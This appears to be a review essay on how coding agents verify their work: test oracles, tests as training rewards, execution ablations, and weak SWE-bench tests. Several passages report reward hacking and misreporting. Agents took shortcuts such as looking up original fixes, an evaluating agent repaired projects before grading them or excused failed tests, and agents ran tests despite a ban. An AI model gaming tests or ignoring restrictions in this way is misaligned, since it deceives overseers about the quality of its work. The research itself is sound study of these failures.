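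Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use leap years to show why an oracle's origin matters. The year 1900 was not a leap year, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A model might write this test:

`assert is_leap_year(1900) == False`

When a model writes a test, it might take the expected answer from the project's documentation, from its memory or from running the function and copying the output. The test looks the same in each case. But if the model copies the output of a faulty function, the test will pass while the fault remains and fail once someone fixes it. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of test oracles that involve language models, and just over half of the oracles used no specification to decide whether a program's behavior was correct.

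### The same mistake in the code and the test

Suppose a European shop asks an agent to make the parser accept prices with commas. The agent assumes that commas separate thousands, removes them and writes this test:

`assert parse_price("19,99") == 1999.0`

The test passes, and rerunning it will never reveal the mistake. The agent needs information from outside its own reading of the request, such as a price list or an answer from the shop.

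*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how faulty code affects the tests a model writes after it. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved short Python tasks, and the researchers kept solutions with faults that were fairly hard to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. The models detected about 14% of the faults when the conversation contained the faulty code and 25% when it contained only the task description.

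Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their tests did not close the gap, and neither the number of tests nor the share of code they covered explained it. Once a model had seen the code, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points, which suggests that the model relied mostly on the code. Even in a new conversation, the models missed three quarters of the faults, so hiding the code solves only part of the problem.

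Agents that can run and revise their code also make this mistake. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models 17 engineering tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends under load. In 249 of 1,020 runs, the agent submitted code that failed an independent evaluation. Other language models classified what had gone wrong with the agents' checks. In 28.5% of the failed runs, the tests shared an error with the code. Poor coverage was more common, at 73.1%, and a run could have several problems.

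Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the errors that escape both a builder and a tester:

`P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)`

*b* is the chance that the builder makes an error on a given task, and *t* is the chance that the tester misses it. The first term is the product of their averages, which would be enough if the two failed independently. The second term, the covariance, is positive when both tend to fail on the same tasks.

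Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The builder makes no errors on the easy tasks and errs on 40% of the hard ones, an average of 20%. The tester would miss 10% of errors on easy tasks and 90% on hard ones, an average of 50%. Multiplying the averages gives undetected errors on 10% of tasks. The true figure is 18%, because all the errors are on hard tasks, where the tester misses 90% of them.

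### Tests as training rewards

Developers also use tests to train coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behavior that earns a reward more likely. If passing a test earns the reward, the model may learn to pass it without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as a model improves. The team treats every verifier as a stand-in for what people want, which users often cannot state fully until they see something go wrong. A good verifier has to be practical to use at scale, faithful to the user's intent and hard to exploit. In the team's view, tests are easy to scale and fairly hard to exploit but capture little of the intent. Language models acting as judges capture more of it but are easier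 to exploit, and expert reviewers are too expensive to use at scale.

The team tried a different kind of verifier on each of four kinds of work. For bug fixing, they used tests and added a monitor that examined the agent's actions and penalized suspicious ones, such as looking up the original fix. They updated the monitor during training as new shortcuts appeared. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the agent passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate therefore fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone looking only at the tests would have preferred the unmonitored agent. But the monitor also decided which passes counted as clean, so any shortcut it missed would have been counted as a clean pass and improved the result.

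Tests are a poor way to check whether a web page looks good or its menus work. A judge that read the code and looked at screenshots rewarded longer and longer code. Replacing it with a judge that clicked through the page in a browser and scored a recording kept the code's length stable. Using this new judge to select training examples raised a model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

For everyday programming, the team based the reward on users' replies. They collected about 125,000 working sessions between Alibaba engineers and a coding assistant, and a language model labeled each reply as positive, neutral or negative. After the opening requests, 3.5% of replies were positive and 20% were negative. Training the model toward approved work and away from rejected work raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same kind of data.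 But users can object only to faults they notice, and most replies expressed no clear approval or disapproval.

Finally, they had an agent evaluate whole projects that other models had built from a written description. At first, it often read the code without running anything. It sometimes repaired the project before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, the agent picked the best of up to four projects, as measured by each project's original tests, in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. With still more detailed instructions, that share fell to 59.6%.

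These experiments show that each verifier had weaknesses and that repairing them helped, but they do not rule out that a single verifier could be enough. They also concern training, and a finished agent may not exploit the tests in its daily work. Sion and April looked for such exploitation in 15 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on three small web services. Its programs passed the hidden tests every time, and only the tests it wrote itself were incomplete.

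### Independent checks and their limits

An obvious remedy is to have someone other than the builder write the tests. Sion and April had a second copy of the same model do this in a new conversation. It wrote its first tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added more. On average, the builder's tests detected 85.1% of 46 deliberately introduced faults, and the separate tester's detected 95.4%.

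One requirement was that a customer who retries a payment must not pay twice, even after logging in again. The builder had implemented this correctly but never tested the second login, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke the rule. The separate tester's tests sometimes caught such changes.

The separate tests also caused false alarms. Every program was correct, but the tests would have blocked release in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of these failures came from a defect in the researchers' testing software, but after they corrected for it, the tests would still have blocked eight correct programs. Using a model from another company, GPT-5.5, brought detection back down to 85.1%. With only one pair of models, the study cannot separate the effect of changing company from the effect of using a weaker tester.

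Hamdi and colleagues had one of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra write code and the other test it without seeing the source. The pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of getting three out of three attempts right, compared with 77.1% for Claude Opus 5 testing its own work in a similar scaffold. The two setups again used different models, so the separation may not explain the whole gain. A separate tester also usually works from the same description as the builder. If the description doesn't say that the shop is European, both may make the same assumption about commas.

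A person who knows the shop could correct that assumption, but people cannot read code as fast as agents produce it. Ghanem adds that a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it. Sion and April propose that people approve a list of what the software must demonstrate before the agent writes any code. For example, the list might require that no user can open another user's documents. The list grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code. Their study did not test whether such lists lead to better decisions.

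Dijkstra's remedy was formal proof, which uses logic to establish that a program meets a precise specification for every input the specification covers, including inputs that tests miss. But the specification itself can be wrong. An agent could validly prove that the parser removes every comma and correctly reads the resulting number, and the parser would still turn "19,99" into 1999. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

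Matsakis expects proof to become more common but doubts that programmers will write the necessary formulas by hand. They will probably describe what they want and have an agent formalize it, which gives the agent another chance to misunderstand. Some requirements are hard to formalize, such as his example of a warning that must appear "in a prominent fashion" on every relevant form. Proofs also take time and computing power, and too much precision can get in the way while a team is still working out what it needs.

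His evidence files, in which an agent records its reasons and inputs, are meant for such cases. In his tool Habeas Codicem, people write the requirements in the project's documentation, and a test fails until an agent has explained how the code meets each one. If a developer has linked a function or test to a requirement, the agent must include it among its inputs. The tool also tells the agent to ask a person before changing a requirement. For the warning, the test could confirm that the agent's file includes the form's code, but not that the agent was right to call the warning prominent.

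### Degrees of independence

The main reply to this view is that agents usually start with some outside evidence. An established project has tests that people wrote before the agent arrived, and often an older version that users already rely on. The agent chooses when to run those tests but does not supply the expected answers. The team can also run a copy of the tests that the agent cannot edit.

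This evidence also has gaps. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle based on the current code or its tests catches later changes but not existing bugs. Old tests also cover little of a new feature, so they are better at showing that an agent has broken nothing than that it has built the right thing.

Ghanem treats independence as a matter of degree, which developers can measure by comparing how often a tester misses the builder's errors with how often it misses errors introduced by someone else. If it misses the builder's errors more often, the tester and the builder share blind spots.

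Even partial independence can help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. This time, agents from several companies wrote it in three programming languages, and the researchers ran 48 versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

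The researchers then combined the versions in every possible group of three and let the majority decide each answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. One very poor version accounted for more than half of the single-version average, and the other versions in its groups usually outvoted it. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three versions share.

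## Whether running code leads to more correct fixes

Lin and colleagues argue that deeper reasoning helps coding agents more than frequent execution, based on an experiment that removed the ability to run code. Without it, an agent should fix far fewer bugs if its reliability comes from checking tools, but nearly as many if it depends mostly on the model's own reasoning.

### Repairs with and without execution

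The study used 200 tasks, the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. It tested three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 at an extra-high reasoning setting, and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each task once at each of five levels of access, for a total of 3,000 runs.

At the lowest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers left the project's dependencies uninstalled. The agent could still read and search the files and try out simple Python expressions. The next two levels gave the agent a budget of one or three test runs. The fourth set no limit but asked the agent to consider whether each run was worth its cost, and the fifth set no conditions at all. The table shows how many of each 100 tasks the agents resolved:

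| Agent and tasks | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

The two commercial agents did better with unlimited execution in three comparisons and worse in one, with an average gain of 1.25 percentage points across the four. For OpenCode, the two differences cancel out.

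Under the ban, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) and took about half as long. Codex, which ran fewer tests to begin with, used 14% fewer tokens on the Lite tasks and 1% fewer on the Verified tasks.

Despite the ban, Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and roughly half of those attempts produced a usable pass or fail. With unlimited access, it got about five usable results per task. To check whether these violations explained the small gap, the researchers repeated the Verified runs using a Claude Code setting that blocked test commands. The agent then resolved 63% of the tasks, compared with 67% with unlimited access.

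The results for the two budgets are harder to interpret because only Codex stayed close to them. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code tried to run tests more than six times per task. OpenCode tried 11 to 13 times, about as often as it did with no limit. Lin and colleagues suggest that OpenCode did best with this budget because test output took up less of the limited text its model can take in. Their counts do not support this, since the budget did not reduce the number of test runs.

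### What a small gap can prove

Every agent attempted the same tasks at every level, so the researchers could compare the results task by task. This paired testing prevents differences in difficulty between tasks from obscuring the effect of execution. The three agents and 200 tasks give 600 pairs of runs with and without execution. In 547 pairs, the agent either succeeded both times or failed both times. In the other 53, the agent succeeded only with execution 29 times and only without it 24 times.

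McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If execution made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction. On the Verified tasks, Claude Code gained nine fixes with execution and lost six. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 61% of the time, so this result is no evidence of an effect. None of the six comparisons was statistically significant.

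Execution may still have an effect, because the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. With 15 changed outcomes among 100 tasks, the split would have to be at least 12 to 3, a gap of nine percentage points, to reach the usual threshold for significance. If execution helped by four or five points, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect it.

Showing that two conditions are practically equal takes a different test. Lin and colleagues first set five points as the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then calculated a 90% confidence interval for each comparison, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, and checked whether all of it lay within five points of zero. Of the six comparisons, only Codex on the Verified tasks passed, with an interval from 0.8 points against execution to 4.8 points in its favor.

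For Claude Code on the same tasks, the nine gains and six losses give an interval from about 3 points against execution to 9 points in its favor. Combining the four comparisons for the commercial agents narrows the interval to between about 1 point against and 4 points in favor. This interval should probably be somewhat wider, because both agents worked on the same tasks. A large benefit looks unlikely for these two agents on these bugs, but a benefit of a few points is quite possible.

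### Why execution changed so little

One explanation from Lin and colleagues is that the agents could find the faulty code by reading. On the tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without execution, it edited at least one of the right files 97% of the time with execution and 98% without. High figures are expected here, because an agent rarely fixes a bug without editing the file that contains it. The tasks it failed both times are more informative, and there it did so 86% of the time with execution and 85% without. For Codex, the figures on such tasks were 91% and 89%.

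Many test runs also gave the agent no useful information. On the tasks it solved both ways, Claude Code ran code 164 times before its first edit, but only 80 of those runs produced a useful clue, such as a line number. The rest ended in setup errors or uninformative output.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how such runs can accumulate. On one SymPy task, an agent ran the same test eight times within nine steps, changing how it filtered the output each time because its filters hid the error message. It then set its changes aside with Git and ran the test on the original code, which showed that the error came from the test environment, not from its patch. Other agents did not know how a project runs its tests, or kept repeating a test without changing the patch.

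Another explanation is that the agents' own checks often missed what was wrong. Among tasks where the agent ran tests after editing but its patch failed the official tests, at least one of those runs passed in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex. These percentages are approximate because the paper's counts of failed tasks are inconsistent. Its table of outcomes lists 58 tasks that Claude Code failed both with and without execution, and 48 for Codex, but its table of test results lists 84 and 55 for what should be the same groups.

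These percentages also count any pass during the run, even if the agent changed the patch afterward. They cover only failed tasks, so they do not show how likely a patch is to be correct once its tests pass.

With unlimited execution, Claude Code made a single edit and never revised it on 54% of the tasks, and Codex did the same on about 60%. If that edit was already right, running a test could only confirm it.

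The results do not show that execution helps more on complicated bugs. On 62 Verified tasks where the human fix changed the code in one place, Claude Code solved 49 with execution and 45 without. On 13 tasks where the fix changed four or more places, Claude Code solved three with execution and six without, while Codex solved eight either way. Lin and colleagues say this refutes the idea that execution helps more with complex bugs, but 13 tasks are too few for that conclusion.

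The models may also have seen some of the fixes during training, because the projects are public. A model that has memorized a fix gains little from testing it. To check for this, the researchers compared the patches that each agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical on 24% of the tasks for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which suggests that the models were mostly not reproducing fixes word for word. But a model can memorize how a project solved a problem and still write the code differently.

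The researchers also point out that the training data for OpenCode's model ends before the release of SWE-bench Verified. This does little to rule out that the model saw the fixes in training, because Verified reuses tasks from the original 2023 SWE-bench, and the fixes had been public for even longer. The experiment may therefore understate how much running code helps when the code is unfamiliar.

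### Asking agents for more tests or fewer

Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did well on SWE-bench Verified while rarely writing new tests. They analyzed 3,000 published runs by six models with the usual instructions, and 2,000 new runs in which they asked two models to write test files and told two others not to.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which the agent changed its behavior as asked | Resolved before | Resolved after |
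|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 new tasks and no longer solved 27 others. Much of this may be chance, because an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4-mini five times on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It resolved 58% of them at least once but only 24% every time. Chen and colleagues ran each version once per task, so they cannot separate the effect of the instruction from this variation. Some of the published runs also used an older release of the scaffold.

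None of these differences was statistically significant, but both models told not to write tests did slightly worse. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The researchers say the results do not establish that models are equally effective with and without writing tests. The effect on token use was much clearer. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output tokens when told to write tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking processed 49% fewer input tokens when told not to.

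The instructions concerned only new test files, not running code in general, and many of those files were not strictly tests. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and only five assertions. A printed value does not pass or fail, so the agent still has to judge whether it is right.

In the published runs, agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed than on tasks they solved (6.5 times versus 4.8). This does not mean that testing does harm, because difficult tasks lead to more failed attempts and more reruns. Simple counts of test runs are therefore a poor measure of the value of testing.

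### Different tools, same access to execution

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three sets of tools in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in Codex with GPT-5.5. The first was the agent's usual set. The second kept the terminal and file-reading tools but removed the file-editing tools. The third replaced all the usual tools with one that runs Python code or terminal commands.

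Each agent attempted 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 self-contained computing tasks three times with each set. The researchers deleted the Git history before the SWE-bench runs so the agents couldn't retrieve the fixes from it.

The share of tasks passed differed by less than three percentage points between the sets of tools. Costs differed much more. On the SWE-bench tasks, Codex cost 20% less with the single tool than with its usual set, partly because it combined several searches into one script. Claude Code cost 14% more with the single tool, although the difference was not statistically significant. It had to write a script for every edit, which added to its output.

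Every set of tools allowed the agent to run code, so the experiment cannot show how much running code helps. It does suggest that giving an agent with a terminal more specialized tools does little to improve correctness. Yang and colleagues also found that the nine runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed on 74% of the SWE-bench tasks for Claude Code and 79% for Codex. Since the outcome of most tasks was the same whichever tools the agent had, a change of tools could make a visible difference on only a minority of them.

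### Choosing better tests

In the experiments so far, the agents themselves chose what to run. The results look better when researchers improve that choice. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) introduces TestPrune, which selects the existing tests that matter most for a particular bug.

TestPrune first has a language model read the issue and name the functions probably at fault. The model then picks ten test files likely to use those functions. TestPrune runs the tests in these files and records which lines of the suspicious functions each test reaches. It selects the test that reaches the most lines, then the one that reaches the most of the remaining lines, and continues until no remaining test reaches a new line. When several tests tie, it keeps up to three or has the model choose. On average, this leaves nine tests from a collection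 of roughly 9,000 to 12,000. They run in 52 seconds, compared with almost 24 minutes for the full collection.

The researchers gave two existing agents a tool that runs the selected tests, and told them to use it at the start and again after writing a patch. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Trae Agent went from 325 to 351 resolved tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent went from 170 to 186 out of 300 on SWE-bench Lite. The paper reports relative increases of 8.0% and 9.4%, which correspond to gains of 5.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Both gains are statistically significant. The average cost per task fell by 8% for Trae Agent and 23% for SWE-agent.

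A Django task shows how the selected tests can help. The bug affected database queries that follow a chain of several relations. With or without TestPrune, the agent's first patch fixed these queries but broke simpler ones that follow a single relation. With the selected tests, the agent discovered this at step 51 and had a correct fix by step 57. Without them, it discovered the problem at step 64, then spent more than 50 steps making and undoing changes before submitting a wrong patch.

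The selected tests also caused some failures. Trae Agent solved 43 new tasks but failed 17 that it had solved before, and SWE-agent solved 24 new tasks but failed eight. In most of these failures, the selected tests did not cover the faulty behavior. They all passed, and the agent treated the task as finished.

These gains come from both better tests and an instruction about when to run them. They do not show how agents that can run tests compare with agents that cannot, because both agents could already run tests before the change. A separate experiment with Agentless, which uses tests to choose among finished patches, comes closer to isolating the effect of test choice. Replacing only its selection of existing tests raised the resolve rate by one to two percentage points.

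### Tests that reproduce the bug

Existing tests rarely cover the reported bug, so many agents begin by writing a test that reproduces it. Guo and colleagues examined whether better reproduction tests lead to better patches. On 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 resolved 74 when it wrote its own tests. When it was given tests from each of three specialized test generators instead, it resolved 71, 71 and 73.

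Even a valid test could mislead the agent by covering only part of the problem. In one Django issue, the administration pages displayed Chinese characters as codes, both in a form for editing data and on a page for viewing it. The generated test checked only the form, so the agent fixed the form and submitted its patch once the test passed. Other generated tests were wrong and would have failed even with the human fix, so they could lead the agent away from the right solution.

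Guo and colleagues designed SWE-Doctor to avoid both problems. It lists the behaviors the issue requires and writes a separate test for each. It then runs these tests in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows the values it is working with. SWE-Doctor uses these observations to write a diagnosis of where the fault probably lies and how it leads to the error. Finally, mini-SWE-agent uses the diagnosis to write the patch and checks the patch against the list of required behaviors.

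The researchers compared SWE-Doctor with mini-SWE-agent and live-SWE-agent, using five models from four companies. On 436 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Doctor resolved an average of 75.7%, which was 2.0 percentage points more than mini-SWE-agent and 3.9 more than live-SWE-agent. On 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro, it resolved 59.4%, leading by 8.9 and 8.0 points respectively. SWE-Doctor cost 64 cents per Pro task, compared with 52 cents for mini-SWE-agent.

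In an ablation on 50 Pro tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the full system resolved 28 tasks, the version without the debugger resolved 24, and mini-SWE-agent resolved 22. The debugger seemed to help only where the generated tests were wrong, with the resolve rate there rising from 40.6% without it to 53.1% with it. Where the tests were valid, the rate was 60% either way. A flawed test may therefore still be useful if the agent studies what happens during the run rather than just trying to make the test pass.

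A difference of four tasks could be due to chance. The advantage of the full SWE-Doctor system is better established, since it averaged 54.0% over five runs, compared with 42.4% for mini-SWE-agent. But like DeskCheck, SWE-Doctor also makes the model spell out what the issue requires, so running code accounts for only part of its advantage.

### Giving agents the human tests

If weak tests limit agents, good ones should help a lot. Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TDFlow* by giving agents the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. One part of the agent reads the failing tests and proposes a patch. TDFlow then reruns the tests, and another part of the agent uses a debugger to investigate each test that still fails and writes a report on it. The first part uses these reports to write the next patch.

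With GPT-5 and human-written tests, TDFlow solved 94.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tests instead, the rate was 68.0%, although the paper's introduction gives it as 69.8%. TDFlow solved 93.3% of the tasks for which all of the model's own tests were valid, meaning that they failed before the human fix and passed after it. Han and colleagues conclude that writing good tests is the main remaining obstacle. But the tasks for which a model can write valid tests may also be easier to solve, which would account for part of that high rate.

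Running the human tests accounts for only part of the gain from them. An agent can also learn the expected result by reading a test, and this experiment used the same tests to judge whether the patch was correct. An agent could have written code that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Three engineers examined all 800 of TDFlow's runs with human tests on SWE-bench Lite and Verified, found seven such cases, and counted them as failures.

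Good tests are not enough by themselves, either. On SWE-bench Lite, several systems that all used GPT-4.1 were given the human-written tests that would grade their work. SWE-agent passed 49.0% of the tasks, even though it could run those tests, while Agentless passed 61.0% and TDFlow 88.8%.

In a more recent comparison using GPT-5.6, *ExecCritic* (2026) found that feedback from model-written tests raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. Feedback from the hidden tests raised it to 89.7%, so the model-written tests achieved about half of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Pro, the model-written tests raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. In another comparison, which used a smaller Qwen model for all repairs and changed only the source of the tests, the feedback could help or harm depending on the source.

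These results support the view that a check is more useful when its expected answers come from outside the agent. But hidden tests exist only because someone has already fixed the bug. For new work, Han and colleagues propose that people write the tests first and leave the coding to the agent. They cite a study of teams at IBM and Microsoft in which writing tests first increased development time by up to 35% and reduced defect density by up to 90%.

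### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced all the models that Lin and colleagues tested, and nobody appears to have repeated their ban on execution with the newer ones. The result would be hard to predict. A stronger model gets more patches right at the first attempt, which leaves fewer errors for tests to reveal. But it may also write better tests and interpret the results more accurately, and the gain of 4.2 points with GPT-5.6 suggests that test feedback can still help a more recent model.

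A repetition would also need harder tasks, since Claude Opus 5 already solves nearly all of the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro.

### Making programs faster

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fixing bugs, where an agent can often work out the right behavior by reading. Improving a program's speed is different, because the agent needs to know how long the code takes to run. Each task in *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this, starts with a program that is correct but deliberately inefficient. The agent has to profile the program to measure where it spends its time, speed it up without breaking it, and confirm that the improvement is repeatable.

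Ordinary tests help little with the last step. If an agent rewrites a slow sorting function and its test checks that the function returns a sorted list, the test passes on both the old and the new version, so it cannot show that the new one is faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that coding agents wrote and projects accepted, timing the code before and after each one. It also ran each fix's tests on the old code, because a test that passes there would not catch a later change that undid the improvement.

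Besides timing the program, *PERFOPT-Bench* uses hidden correctness tests and audits the agent's actions, because some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark. Neither study compares agents with and without execution. An agent that could not run the program might still recognize an inefficient method by reading the code, but it could not measure whether its change had made the program faster.

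## What a passing test run shows about a patch

A passing test run is evidence that a patch is correct only if correct patches pass more often than wrong ones. The confidence a patch deserves after passing also depends on how likely it was to be correct before the run.

### The arithmetic of a pass

Bayes' formula, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence, combines these quantities:

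`P(correct | pass) = c × p / (c × p + w × (1 − p))`

Here *p* is the share of patches that are correct before testing, *c* is the chance that a correct patch passes the tests, and *w* is the chance that a wrong patch passes them.

As an illustration, suppose an agent writes 2,000 patches and 65% of them are correct. Of the correct patches, 5% fail because some tests are flaky or overly strict. The tests are also weak, so 80% of the wrong patches pass. Then 1,235 of the 1,300 correct patches pass, but so do 560 of the 700 wrong ones. Of the patches that pass, 69% are correct, barely more than the 65% among all patches. If better tests let only 20% of the wrong patches through, 140 of them pass and the share of passing patches that are correct rises to 90%.

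On a hard task, where only 10% of the patches are correct, the same tests leave much more doubt:

| Correct before testing | Correct after a pass, if wrong patches pass 80% of the time | Correct after a pass, if wrong patches pass 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 69% | 90% |
| 10% | 12% | 35% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by *c* divided by *w*, which is about 1.2 for the weak tests and 4.75 for the better ones. If correct and wrong patches pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds, however many tests there were.

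Weak tests are still worth running, because a failure can be more informative than a pass. In the first example, 65 correct patches and 140 wrong ones fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a patch is correct from 65% to 32%.

Nobody knows the exact inputs for a particular patch, but wrong patches could realistically pass at a high rate when agents choose their own checks. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, most of the failed patches that agents had tested had passed at least one run.

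### Retrying until the tests pass

An agent that starts afresh after every failure will eventually produce a patch that passes, but that patch is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first attempt. On the hard task with the better tests, a first attempt has a 9.5% chance of producing a correct patch that passes, an 18% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes, and a 72.5% chance of failing. A patch that passes therefore has a 35% chance of being correct, however many attempts it took. Retrying mostly replaces failures, which the user could see, with wrong patches that look finished.

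Retrying can lower the share of accepted patches that are correct. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are the easier kind, for which 65% of its patches are correct. With the better tests, 74% of the patches that pass on the first attempt are correct. If the agent retries every task until a patch passes, only 62% of the accepted patches are correct, because the additional ones come disproportionately from hard tasks.

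Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on two benchmarks of short Python problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted solutions that passed each benchmark's original tests, then checked them against a much larger set of tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. As a result, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes, and extended the comparison to a third benchmark.

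Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan also gave each accepted correct solution one point and subtracted up to eight points for each accepted wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they ignored the cost of computing power. When the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the reward for a correct one, the best policy for a weak model could be to make no attempts.

Coding agents usually read the error message and revise their patch instead of starting over, so these calculations do not describe them exactly. A revision may remove the fault, which makes the next patch more likely to be correct, or it may change only what the failing test checks, which makes a wrong patch more likely to pass.

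Rerunning flaky tests on an unchanged patch can also produce a pass by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording every attempt, so that a reviewer can see how many runs it took to get a pass.

### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

Wrong patches can pass even tests written by a project's own developers. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks that at least one agent had solved. They ran these tests on the human fix and the agents' patches, and two of the researchers examined the cases where the results differed.

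One task came from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and it was supposed to cope with missing data. One agent's patch included these lines:

```python
y = data["y"].dropna()
x = data["x"].dropna()
```

The patch removes missing values from each column separately. If an x value is missing but its y value is present, the columns end up with different lengths and the patch stops with an error. A correct fix has to drop the whole pair. The patch passed the original test because that test had missing data in both columns.

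The researchers found insufficient tests in 36 tasks, including 26 in SWE-bench Verified, even though people had screened its tasks. They also found that the program that reads the test logs often misread them, for instance when a test's name and result were on separate lines. The benchmark had recorded 345 wrong patches as passes in its Lite and Verified versions. Correcting these errors had little effect on individual scores, with the leading agent on Verified dropping from 55.0% to 53.6%.

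A year later, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively and found far more. A language model first wrote tests for code that the existing tests never ran around each human fix. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and the researchers used these to generate tests that would catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in Verified. Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184, or about 20%, failed the new ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

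In one Django task, the patch had to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The human fix converted the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches did not, and they passed the original test because its password was `secret`. A numeric password would have caused an error. It is debatable whether these patches are wrong, because the paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

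If all the rejections are justified, about 80% of these agents' patches that passed the original tests were correct. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems, which found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, so about 92% were correct. The estimates differ partly because the researchers studied different agents and searched for faults in different ways.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the second search strengthened a similar share of the tests as on Verified, although agents solved far fewer Pro tasks. When OpenAI audited Pro, engineers reviewed the tasks that an automated filter had flagged. They identified inadequate test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, while OpenAI's reviewing agents put the figure at 4.1%.

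### Correct patches that failed

The audit that led OpenAI to stop reporting Verified scores in February 2026 mostly concerned the opposite error. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them.

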